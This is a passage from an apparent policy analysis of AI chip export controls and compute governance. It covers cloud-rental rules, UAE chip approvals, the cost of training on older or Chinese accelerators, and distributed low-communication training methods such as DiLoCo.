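The exporter must obtain records showing whether the data center's customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation, which gives the exporter a strong reason not to ship. The rule also covers middlemen, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese company. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to learn about their customers' customers.

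*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could keep billing and technical records for investigators, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Providers can't verify finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper also warns that customers will move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules.

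A customer could stay under the limit at every site by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. If the customer linked the sites to train one model, BIS would count them together. But running finished models doesn't require linked sites, and 7,000 H100s could serve well over a hundred copies of a large model. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing large training runs than to limiting the use of finished models.

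It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to users. That exemption covers much of the ordinary business of companies like ByteDance, but someone has to verify that a cluster reported as a recommendation system isn't also used for other work.

Providers could disconnect, within days, most of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in rented training clusters if their governments or suppliers insisted. The United States loses this option when chips enter China, because nobody outside the country can disconnect the larger stock there.

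A cutoff doesn't take away a model the customer has already trained on rented chips, though, because the customer can download the weights and run them elsewhere. The November rule allows 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence for certain existing arrangements. The training run in the GPT-4 example needed 10,000 H100s for eleven weeks, so a customer with a rented cluster of that size could start such a run after the rule took effect and finish before the deadline.

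Cutting off all rentals could also increase smuggling. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* observes that Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while they could apparently rent them legally. Chips rented under a license, with good records, may be safer for the United States than the same number of smuggled chips. The rule makes such licenses possible, because BIS will consider applications case by case. A ban makes more sense for the biggest clusters, which are hard to smuggle and are the most valuable for training.

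### Vendor support and commercial refusals

Nvidia can refuse customers on its own initiative. It has indicated that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. BIS used the same share in its reading of the older rule. Nvidia's limit alone would let a company with 100,000 GPUs rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers. The government's limit of about 750 H100s is far stricter, but enforcing it depends on someone finding the violation.

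Nvidia or a server maker could also stop supplying repairs, spare parts and software updates to an operator that broke its contract. This seems largely untested as a way to enforce export controls. It would hurt big training clusters most, because a fault in one GPU can interrupt work on thousands of others. New rack designs that rely on specialized cooling and networking would probably suffer sooner than older servers.

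Even so, disabling the hardware would take a long time. If 5 percent of chips fail permanently each year, about 86 percent still work after three years without any replacements. Owners can fix many faults with a reboot, and they can take parts from broken servers or buy them from dealers who do little to vet customers. Software already installed continues to work.

### The UAE's approvals

Until July 2026, the UAE was in an export control group that included China and Yemen, and American companies needed licences that could take months to get, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

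In 2025, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. If a GB300 has the 8-bit speed of a B300, each approval covers about 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eight clusters like the one in the GPT-4 example. By CSIS's conversion, the basic cap in the Diffusion Framework would have allowed each country only about 13,000 GB300s in total, although a company that met the security standards could have exceeded it.

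On July 10, 2026, the United States moved the UAE into the same export-control group as many US allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that US officials cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran and its trade and investment. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now buy chips without a licence until April 6, 2027. To keep that status automatically, they have to become American companies, but the rule doesn't define what that involves. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to have mostly American investors. That would give the US government more legal power over G42, but the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi.

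The November rule did not end this special treatment. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the UAE now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. Saudi Arabia's position is weaker. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi access depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

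Approvals don't show how many chips are running, as the H200 licences for China demonstrated, and no official count for the UAE seems to be public. Electricity supply gives only a loose upper limit. The whole Middle East had about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity in late 2026, which could power at most 800,000 H100s if it ran nothing else and needed no cooling, so the actual number must be far lower.

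G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, and the July rule cites cooperation between BIS's local officer and the Emirati authorities as a reason for trust. No proven diversion of advanced chips from G42's approved data centers appears to be public. This is mildly encouraging but weak evidence, because Epoch AI's middle assumption is that investigators detect only a quarter of chip smuggling. Southeast Asia has a suspected case of diversion, the missing Megaspeed GPUs. Malaysia now plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

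Licence-free status also means BIS loses its usual chance to examine a buyer and set conditions. The April deadline partly makes up for this, since G42 has a reason to behave well while it hopes for an extension. But Park expects the uncertainty over what counts as an American company to continue for as long as Washington sees a commercial benefit and no evidence of risk. The UAE's importance in the war and its investments in America may therefore affect the decision on an extension as much as G42's record with chips does.

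### Whether dependence on the next shipment lasts

A host that wants more chips has a good reason to respect the conditions on those it already has. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face new licence requirements, a worse status under export controls and restrictions on their exports to the United States. Data centers that continue serving Chinese customers without a licence also risk losing future supplies. Many other forms of control rely on the threat of lost supplies, because a foreign operator can ignore an audit request more easily than it can find a replacement for Nvidia's chips.

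A simple calculation shows how much a host could lose. Suppose its stock of chips would grow by a factor of g each year, but it loses all new supplies and a fraction d of its chips fails each year. After t years, it is missing 1 − ((1 − d)/g)^t of the computing power it had planned to have. With a 5 percent failure rate, the losses are as follows:

| Planned yearly growth | Missing after one year | Missing after three years |
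|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 62% | 95% |
| 1.3 times | 27% | 61% |
| None, with failed chips replaced | 5% | 14% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the existing stock. A host with 500,000 chips that plans to expand quickly depends on the next shipment as much as one with 5,000. The threat weakens when the host has enough computing power for its purposes and no longer wants to grow.

The Gulf and Malaysia will need large deliveries of chips for several years if even part of their projected data center growth happens. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centers in operation, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 gigawatts in planning. The projections for Malaysia imply growth of about 2.4 times a year between 2023 and 2027.

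Other suppliers would reduce the loss. If a competitor could provide a fraction r of the chips a host had planned to buy, every figure in the table would shrink by that fraction. If r were 30 percent, the fastest-growing host would lack 43 percent of its planned computing power after a year instead of 62 percent.

Few suppliers could replace Nvidia now. No competitor matches its Blackwell chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Huawei doesn't, but the chips approved for G42 alone are equivalent to between a tenth and more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Chinese buyers want Huawei's chips too. Huawei could perhaps supply one favored customer, but not the Gulf and Southeast Asia at the rate they plan to build.

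Writing about the Diffusion Framework in 2025, CSIS warned that American pressure might encourage host countries to look for alternatives. It said a group of them might build a "mid-tier AI stack" that met their needs outside Washington's control, and that the framework might also push them toward open-weight models. This is a plausible long-term danger because running good open models takes much less hardware than competing to train the best ones. Heavy dependence on a single company also carries risks unrelated to export controls. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how a crisis at Nvidia in November threatened to complicate the region's plans.

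Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf depend on each other, and that Gulf states can gain autonomy gradually by becoming part of America's computing network. This mutual dependence makes a break less likely, but it also makes the American threat of a cutoff less believable, because a cutoff would cost Nvidia sales, strand American data centers and anger a military partner.

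The evidence so far suggests that dependence on American chips still deters at least open defiance by host governments, because growth is fast and alternatives are scarce. American policy has been a bigger weakness. Washington replaced a detailed set of worldwide conditions with individual deals, then gave the UAE better access partly as a reward for help in a war. A host may reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than careful records of its chips.

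Small diversions are also hard to punish by withholding chips from a whole country. One percent of G42's approved chips would be 350 GB300s, well above the November rule's limit for remote access by Chinese companies. If those chips disappeared, Washington would probably pursue the people responsible rather than stop the country's deliveries.

Cutting off new chips puts a host further behind the leading developers over time, because its old chips soon become outdated. But a cutoff may not stop the host from developing a particular dangerous capability with the chips it already has. A government that used 80,000 H100-equivalents for a forbidden training run could finish it in weeks or months, before the loss of the next shipment did it much harm.

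## What a training cluster built from older or weaker chips costs

A developer who can't buy the newest chips can still train a large model on a greater number of older or slower ones. A simple equation gives a first estimate of how many:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Suppose a training run takes 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and has to finish in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. The chips then need a combined peak speed of about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second. Dividing that by the speed of each chip in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training until recently, gives the following:

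| Chip | Launched | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 trillion | 13,000 | up to 18 MW |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 trillion | 29,000 | 20 MW |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 93,000 | 37 MW |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 trillion | 196,000 | 78 MW |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 231,000 | 69 MW |

The H20 is barely faster than the V100 and uses more power. For training, a Chinese company would be better off with A100s from 2020.

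The A100 and H100 speeds used here match those in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and the V100 speed matches the server specifications in the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). That report lists the A100 at twice the speed used here, probably because its figure includes a speedup from skipping zeros, which ordinary training rarely uses.

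### Why the penalty is larger than the equation suggests

The table assumes that every cluster reaches 40 percent utilization, but a cluster with more and weaker chips is harder to keep busy.

Memory is one reason. At about 16 bytes per weight, training a model with a trillion weights takes 16 terabytes before counting any intermediate results. The next table shows how many chips it takes to hold one copy, and how fast each chip can exchange data with others in the same server:

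| Chip | Memory | Chips per copy of the model | Link speed per second | Link speed per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 56 | 1,800 GB | 0.8 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB | 200 | 900 GB | 0.9 GB |
| H800 | 80 GB | 200 | 400 GB | 0.4 GB |
| A100 | 80 GB | 200 | 600 GB | 1.9 GB |
| H20 | 96 GB | 167 | 900 GB | 6.1 GB |
| V100 | 32 GB | 500 | 300 GB | 2.4 GB |

The 231,000 V100s would have about three times the total memory of the 29,000 H100s. But the developer would have to split each copy of the model across 500 chips instead of 200, and each split creates more data to send.

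Slow links between chips leave the chips idle while they wait for data. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, including two seconds of waiting. If the links are half as fast, the wait grows to four seconds and the step to twelve, so a cluster that ran at 40 percent of its peak computing speed falls to about 33 percent. Engineers can reduce the wait by sending data while the chips calculate, but the chips still sit idle if sending takes longer than calculating.

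The last column of the table shows that slow links are mainly a problem for chips like the H800, which have fast arithmetic but restricted links. Older chips have slower links but also slower arithmetic, so they wait less than their link speeds suggest. They are at a disadvantage when data has to leave the server. A server usually holds eight chips, so one copy of the model would take up 63 V100 servers but only 25 H100 servers. The network between servers is much slower than the links inside them, with a typical connection carrying 50 gigabytes per second (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025).

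Using more chips also leaves less work for each one. Developers can process only so much text in one step before adding more stops improving the result, so each V100 would get about an eighth as much work per step as an H100. Many developers also arrange chips like an assembly line, with each group handling a few of the model's layers. The later groups sit idle at the start of a step and the earlier ones at the end. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that this idle time was initially 30 percent when Huawei trained a model on 8,192 of its Ascend chips, and that engineers cut it to 7 percent by dividing the work more finely.

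Older chips also can't use the newest number formats. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but the A100 and V100 have no 8-bit format suited to training. A developer that could do the whole run in 8 bits at the same utilization would need only 15,000 H100s or 6,400 B300s, while one using A100s would still need 93,000. Real gains are smaller because some steps need higher precision. The B300 can also do 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit. IFP found in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet using that extra speed for training, but the disadvantage of older chips will grow if they learn to.

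Finally, a cluster with more chips has more frequent failures. At the rate of GPU failures in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 29,000 H100s would have one failure every 2.7 hours, and a cluster of 231,000 V100s would have one every 21 minutes. If restarting and repeating the work since the last save takes ten minutes per failure, the H100 cluster loses 6 percent of its time and the V100 cluster loses a third. The second-hand V100 cluster described earlier had incidents at about four times Meta's rate. At that rate, the large V100 cluster would spend more time recovering than training, unless its engineers found a way to keep the other chips training after a fault.

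These penalties multiply. On paper, it takes 7.9 V100s to replace one H100. If the V100s reached 30 percent utilization instead of 40 percent and lost a third of their time to failures, it would take about 16. That estimate doesn't include the failures that the additional chips would cause.

### Measured utilization

Utilization has varied at least as much with the model and the software as with the chip. Percentages here are shares of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, as far as the sources specify it:

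| Chips | Training run | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Beam, pre-training | 21%, or 18% with restarts |
| 2,048 Nvidia H800s | DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 31–39% |
| 8,192 Huawei Ascends | Pangu Ultra | over 50% |
| About 6,000 Huawei Ascends | Pangu Ultra MoE | 30%, up from 18.9% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training | 34%, up from 12% |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the lowest figure for a finished system, 18 percent, on the newest chip, the B300. At that figure, the example would need 29,000 B300s, as many as the H100s in the first table. The equal counts don't mean the chips are equally good. A faster chip is harder to keep supplied with data, and Beam's model activates only some of its weights for each token, which makes training less regular.

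Huawei's two Pangu models show how much model design matters. Pangu Ultra uses all its weights for every token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts. These parts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, and some chips get more work than others.

Skilled engineering can replace a large number of chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that a team in Shenzhen nearly tripled its chip utilization when it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Ascend 910Cs. Before the improvements, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' time. The 910C's speed is uncertain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* implies 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and IFP implies about 750 trillion. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) gives 353 trillion, probably for each of the chip's two halves. If each chip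 performs 700 trillion operations per second, the example needs 142,000 chips with the Shenzhen team's original software and 48,000 with the improved version.

### The penalty in money

Rental prices already allow for the slowness of old chips. IFP lists median cloud prices from late 2025 for servers with eight chips. At those prices and 40 percent utilization, the 100-day run would cost:

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Rent for the run | Power, including servers |
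|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $5.16 | $160 million | 24 MW |
| H200 | $2.82 | $200 million | 37 MW |
| A100 | $1.38 | $310 million | 75 MW |
| V100 | $0.47 | $260 million | 101 MW |

By this measure, using the oldest chips costs less than twice as much as using the newest. But probably no cloud company has 231,000 V100s in one well-connected cluster, and building one would cost more than these rents suggest because the network has to connect every chip.

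IFP uses a method that includes the network. It assumes that servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent. It then scales the server cost with rental prices, the network with the number of chips, and the energy with power use. An H200 cluster of equal speed costs about 50 percent more. The same method, with the A100's speed corrected, gives the other two:

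| Cluster | Cost relative to B300s using 16-bit arithmetic | Cost relative to B300s using 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H200, in the same format | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| A100, in 16-bit | 3 times | 6 times |
| V100, in 16-bit | 5 times | 10 times |

The network accounts for two thirds of the V100 cluster's cost. That share is probably too high, because slow chips can use a cheaper network. But the method leaves out failures and lower utilization, which would raise the cost. A cost penalty of three to ten times seems reasonable for training on chips five to eight years old. The penalty is smaller for running finished models. IFP finds the H200 about as cost-effective as Blackwell chips for many of these tasks, and up to five times less cost-effective for the tasks that best suit Blackwell.

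Buying weakened chips is expensive too. IFP puts the H20 at $11,500, a little under half the average price of an H100. The 196,000 H20s in the example would cost about $2.2 billion, compared with $730 million for the H100s. Used A100s would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion at Barkr's asking prices.

Electricity adds little to the total cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the cluster for 100 days would cost about $9 million with H200s and $24 million with V100s, not counting cooling. Buildings add more. If a data center costs $10 million per megawatt, a figure used purely for illustration, housing the H200s would cost $370 million and the V100s about $1 billion. The owner could reuse the building, but first has to find a site with enough power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing power of AI clusters per watt has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year,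 so a cluster with hardware five years behind needs more than four times the electricity for the same computing power.

### Delay

An owner who can't afford more chips can train for longer instead. With 10,000 chips at 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10 months on H100s and more than six years on V100s.

The owner of the V100s shouldn't start at once, though. If algorithms reduce the computation needed threefold each year, waiting a month shortens a six-year run by much more than a month. It pays to wait until the run would take about 11 months and only then begin:

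| 10,000 chips of this type | Finish if started at once | Finish with the best starting date |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| A100 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| H20 | 5.4 years | 2.5 years |
| V100 | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |

The V100s are an eighth as fast as the H100s, but their owner finishes less than two years later, assuming the owner learns of the better algorithms and the chips keep working in the meantime. Limiting a rival to old chips therefore delays a fixed capability by less than the chips' speed suggests, although the delay is still long for a government trying to keep a lead.

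### The 2020 cost model

The best-known argument that old chips are too expensive comes from two papers CSET published in 2020. Khan and Mann's *AI Chips* concluded that costs and delays are at least ten times greater with older AI chips than with the best ones, mostly because older chips use so much energy. Khan's *Why AI Chips Matter* gave the same tenfold figure for a chip's total cost over three years.

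That figure doesn't apply to the chips in the tables above, because it compares state-of-the-art chips with much older technology. Khan counted a chip as state-of-the-art if its manufacturing process was in the 16-nanometer class or better. Even the oldest chip in the tables, the V100, meets that definition with its 12-nanometer process.

Higher chip prices have also made electricity a smaller share of the total cost. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* lists the model's assumptions for a chip on what was then the newest process: $238 for manufacturing, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, or $426 in total. A 700-watt chip running for a year uses about $610 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip costs $426, electricity soon becomes the main expense, and an inefficient chip is a bad bargain even if it's free. But an H100 costs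 about $25,000, and a year's electricity is only 2 or 3 percent of that. The price now covers scarce memory and Nvidia's profit as well as silicon.

The industry site SemiWiki also criticized how the model spread the cost of factory equipment over time. It found that the model's capital costs matched SemiWiki's own figures for an old process but diverged for newer ones. That mattered more in 2020, when the comparison depended on what chips cost to make.

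Today the main penalty is that older or weaker chips deliver less computing per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of new AI chips has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Three-year-old technology bought at its original price would therefore cost about 3.3 times as much for the same performance. Used chips usually sell for less than their original price, which reduces the penalty.

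### What DeepSeek-V3 shows

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the final training run cost $5.576 million. This widely repeated figure leaves out earlier experiments and staff. Buying 2,048 chips at $25,000 each would have cost about $51 million.

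The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general formulas that such a model needs 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. A per-token figure from Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek implies 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. These two totals produce the range of 31 to 39 percent in the utilization table. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so it used a smaller share of the chips' capacity in that format.

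To work around the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers avoided splitting individual layers between chips, which creates the most traffic, and limited how many servers each token could be sent to. They also had chips send data while calculating. Working around the restriction took engineering time, but utilization was about what developers with unrestricted chips expect.

The model's design saved far more. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues put its training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives an elevenfold gap in chip-hours between the two models, and the tenfold difference in operations explains most of it.

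DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that restricting the links between chips doesn't by itself stop a skilled company. It is weaker evidence about old chips, because an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Training DeepSeek-V3 also took less than a fifth of the computation estimated for GPT-4, and American companies could use the same design on far more chips.

### Training on Chinese chips

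Huawei's Ascend chips are a harder test because they do arithmetic more slowly and their software is less mature. Training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 10^25 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. If its 8,192 chips were 910Bs, which are a third as fast as an H100, the run would have taken about three months.

Pangu Ultra MoE allows a more direct comparison with DeepSeek-V3, because the two models are similar in size and design. Huawei processed 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that speed, training on DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 117 days, whereas DeepSeek needed 54 days with a third as many H800s. Each H800 therefore processed tokens about six times as fast as each Ascend. If the Ascends were also 910Bs, the ratio based on the chips' specifications would be only three.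 DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic probably accounts for part of the difference.

The largest documented case is the training of LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released on June 30, 2026. Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). Meituan's page for the model, *LongCat-2.0*, reports pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, so pre-training again took about 10^25 FLOP. The page also reports that Meituan never had to return to an earlier save because the training had gone wrong, which suggests that a cluster of this size can be reliable enough for such a run.

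Meituan says on its page that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each accelerator averaged at most 58 trillion useful operations per second, about a seventh to a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting 100 days would need about 200,000 such accelerators.

This is a rough estimate based on Meituan's own description. The Decoder noted that Meituan hadn't named the chip maker and that outsiders couldn't easily verify its account at release. Anyone can now download the model and test its abilities, but that doesn't reveal which chips trained it.

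Other claims are weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training system built on V3's, with code checked against versions written for Nvidia's software, so Ascends may have done only part of the training. *GLM-5*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, relays a Reuters report that Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Ascends.

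Tom's Hardware points out that the Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was post-training, which is much less demanding than pre-training. It also cites reports that DeepSeek never completed a successful run for its planned R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei engineers helping on site. These cases suggest that large runs on Chinese chips are possible, but take about six times as many chips as runs on H800s and are more likely to fail.

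### Which actors the penalty stops

A large state can afford such a cluster. Even at the $110,000 per H200 that sellers in China were asking in late October 2026, the 29,000 chips in the example would cost about $3.2 billion. That is less than half of the estimated $7 billion that the hardware in xAI's Colossus had cost by March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that any strategy for excluding well-resourced states from advanced AI may fail because they can buy many older chips instead. That seems right for a single training run of this size.

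Chip supply limits a state more than money does. Huawei made about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. If they performed like Meituan's accelerators, a 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy a sixth of them for 100 days. A run ten times as large would need 2 million chips to finish in the same time, more than Huawei made in those two years. The disadvantage of weaker chips also applies to every experiment and every copy of a model the state runs, so they hold it back in a long competition even when they can't prevent a particular run.

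Some large companies and medium-sized states could afford a cluster of A100s at three to six times the normal cost, but the cluster's extra size may be a bigger problem for them than its price. They would need 93,000 chips and 75 megawatts of power, which would be hard to obtain quietly.

A small group can't train a model of this size, whatever chips it uses. Even on rented B300s, the run costs about $160 million. At IFP's price, $1 million of V100 time buys about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The 128 V100s in the second-hand cluster would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. They would also have too little memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with the common method, which requires 10.7 terabytes. With 32 gigabytes per chip, the cluster would have about 4 terabytes.

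## Training across many small or distant clusters

A group that can't assemble one large cluster may have several small ones. Chips that train a model together normally have to pool their changes to its weights after every step, so ten clusters of 1,000 chips don't automatically do the work of one cluster of 10,000.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained over the internet. At 16 bits per weight, one full set of changes to the model takes up 144 gigabytes. A typical connection between servers in a data center can carry that in about 3 seconds, but an internet connection of 1 gigabit per second needs 19 minutes. The calculations for each training step took only about 40 seconds. Sending a full set of changes over that internet connection for each of the run's roughly 140,000 steps would have taken more than five years.

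### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the method:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps. In most of their experiments, H was 30.
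3. Site m works out how far its weights have moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The sites average these changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M, where M is the number of sites.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses Δ to update θ_old. All the sites copy the result and start again.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average drop is 0.07, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.93. The outer optimizer also takes earlier rounds into account, a technique called momentum. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, the optimizer can move it below 0.93. Google's researchers found that using momentum gives much better models than simple averaging.

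DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H. In its basic form, though, the sites still have to send all their changes at once and wait for the result. Later versions send the model in pieces while the chips keep calculating, and they compress the changes. The table shows what this would save for a 72-billion-weight model over a connection of 1 gigabit per second:

| Method | Data a site sends each time | Sending time per training step |
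|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 144 GB | 19 minutes |
| DiLoCo, every 30 steps | 144 GB | 38 seconds |
| The same, with 4-bit changes | 36 GB | 10 seconds |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 30 steps | 2 GB | half a second |

Too much compression can make a model worse. In Google's tests on a small model, compressing changes to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Covenant-72B still used 2 bits, and its sites sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. This probably worked because each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round.

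FlexDeMo is another method of the same kind as DiLoCo. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlexDeMo reaches a loss similar to that of full synchronization and is much faster.

### How much training suffers

When sites train alone, their models drift apart, and averaging doesn't fully repair that. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models with the same amount of data in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was:

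| Model size, in weights | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two sites it disappears. But making up even a small difference in loss takes a lot of computation. By the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, lowering the loss by 1.1 percent takes about 25 percent more computation. Eight sites training the 2.4-billion-weight model therefore achieved about as much as six and a half would have with ordinary training.

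Exchanging updates less often reduces traffic further but raises the loss, though less for large models. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that much bigger models would need. For chips to spend half their time calculating, ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps would need 4.3.

Another weakness of basic DiLoCo is that every site has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If one site fails, the others carry on.

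Experiments with this method used up to 9 billion weights and eight groups of chips. The 9-billion-weight model scored 68.0 percent on text tests, compared with 67.8 percent for ordinary training. On image tests it scored 55.3 percent, compared with 56.2 percent. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run, so an owner could add older hardware to a cluster of newer chips without slowing the newer ones down.

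These researchers also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) says in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, that the connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same connections. The researchers call the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. They don't report how good the model from this run was.

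### The largest runs over the internet

Google's experiment used the company's own data centers. The Covenant-72B training run is a better guide to what small, independent sites can do, because anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each site was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and at most 20 sites could contribute to each round. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described the run as the largest of its kind.

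By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it compares with other runs as follows:

| Run | Where | Weights | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Data center | 671 billion | about 3 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Data center | 1.6 trillion | about 10^25 |
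| GPT-4 | Data center | not published | 2 × 10^25 (estimate) |

GPT-4 took about 40 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The gap between Covenant-72B and the leading models of 2026 is probably much larger.

Covenant-72B is a respectable model for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of common sense. Differences in training data could account for some of these results. Distributed training runs can also go badly. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25.

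Lidin and colleagues report that the sites calculated for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was about 82 percent.

The 94.5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the reported connection limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each site's compressed changes came to about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, uploading them would take more than two minutes and downloading the changes from all the other sites would take another ten, so the chips would have been busy only about 60 percent of the time. The limits may have applied to each chip rather than each site, or the sites may have had faster connections than stated.

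### Memory, dropouts and diminishing returns

With DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, Covenant-72B needs about 1.15 terabytes, which is most of the memory on eight B200s. Its developers had to move some of the data between the GPUs and the servers' ordinary memory to make room. A site with 16 H100s could use this method to train a model with at most 80 billion weights.

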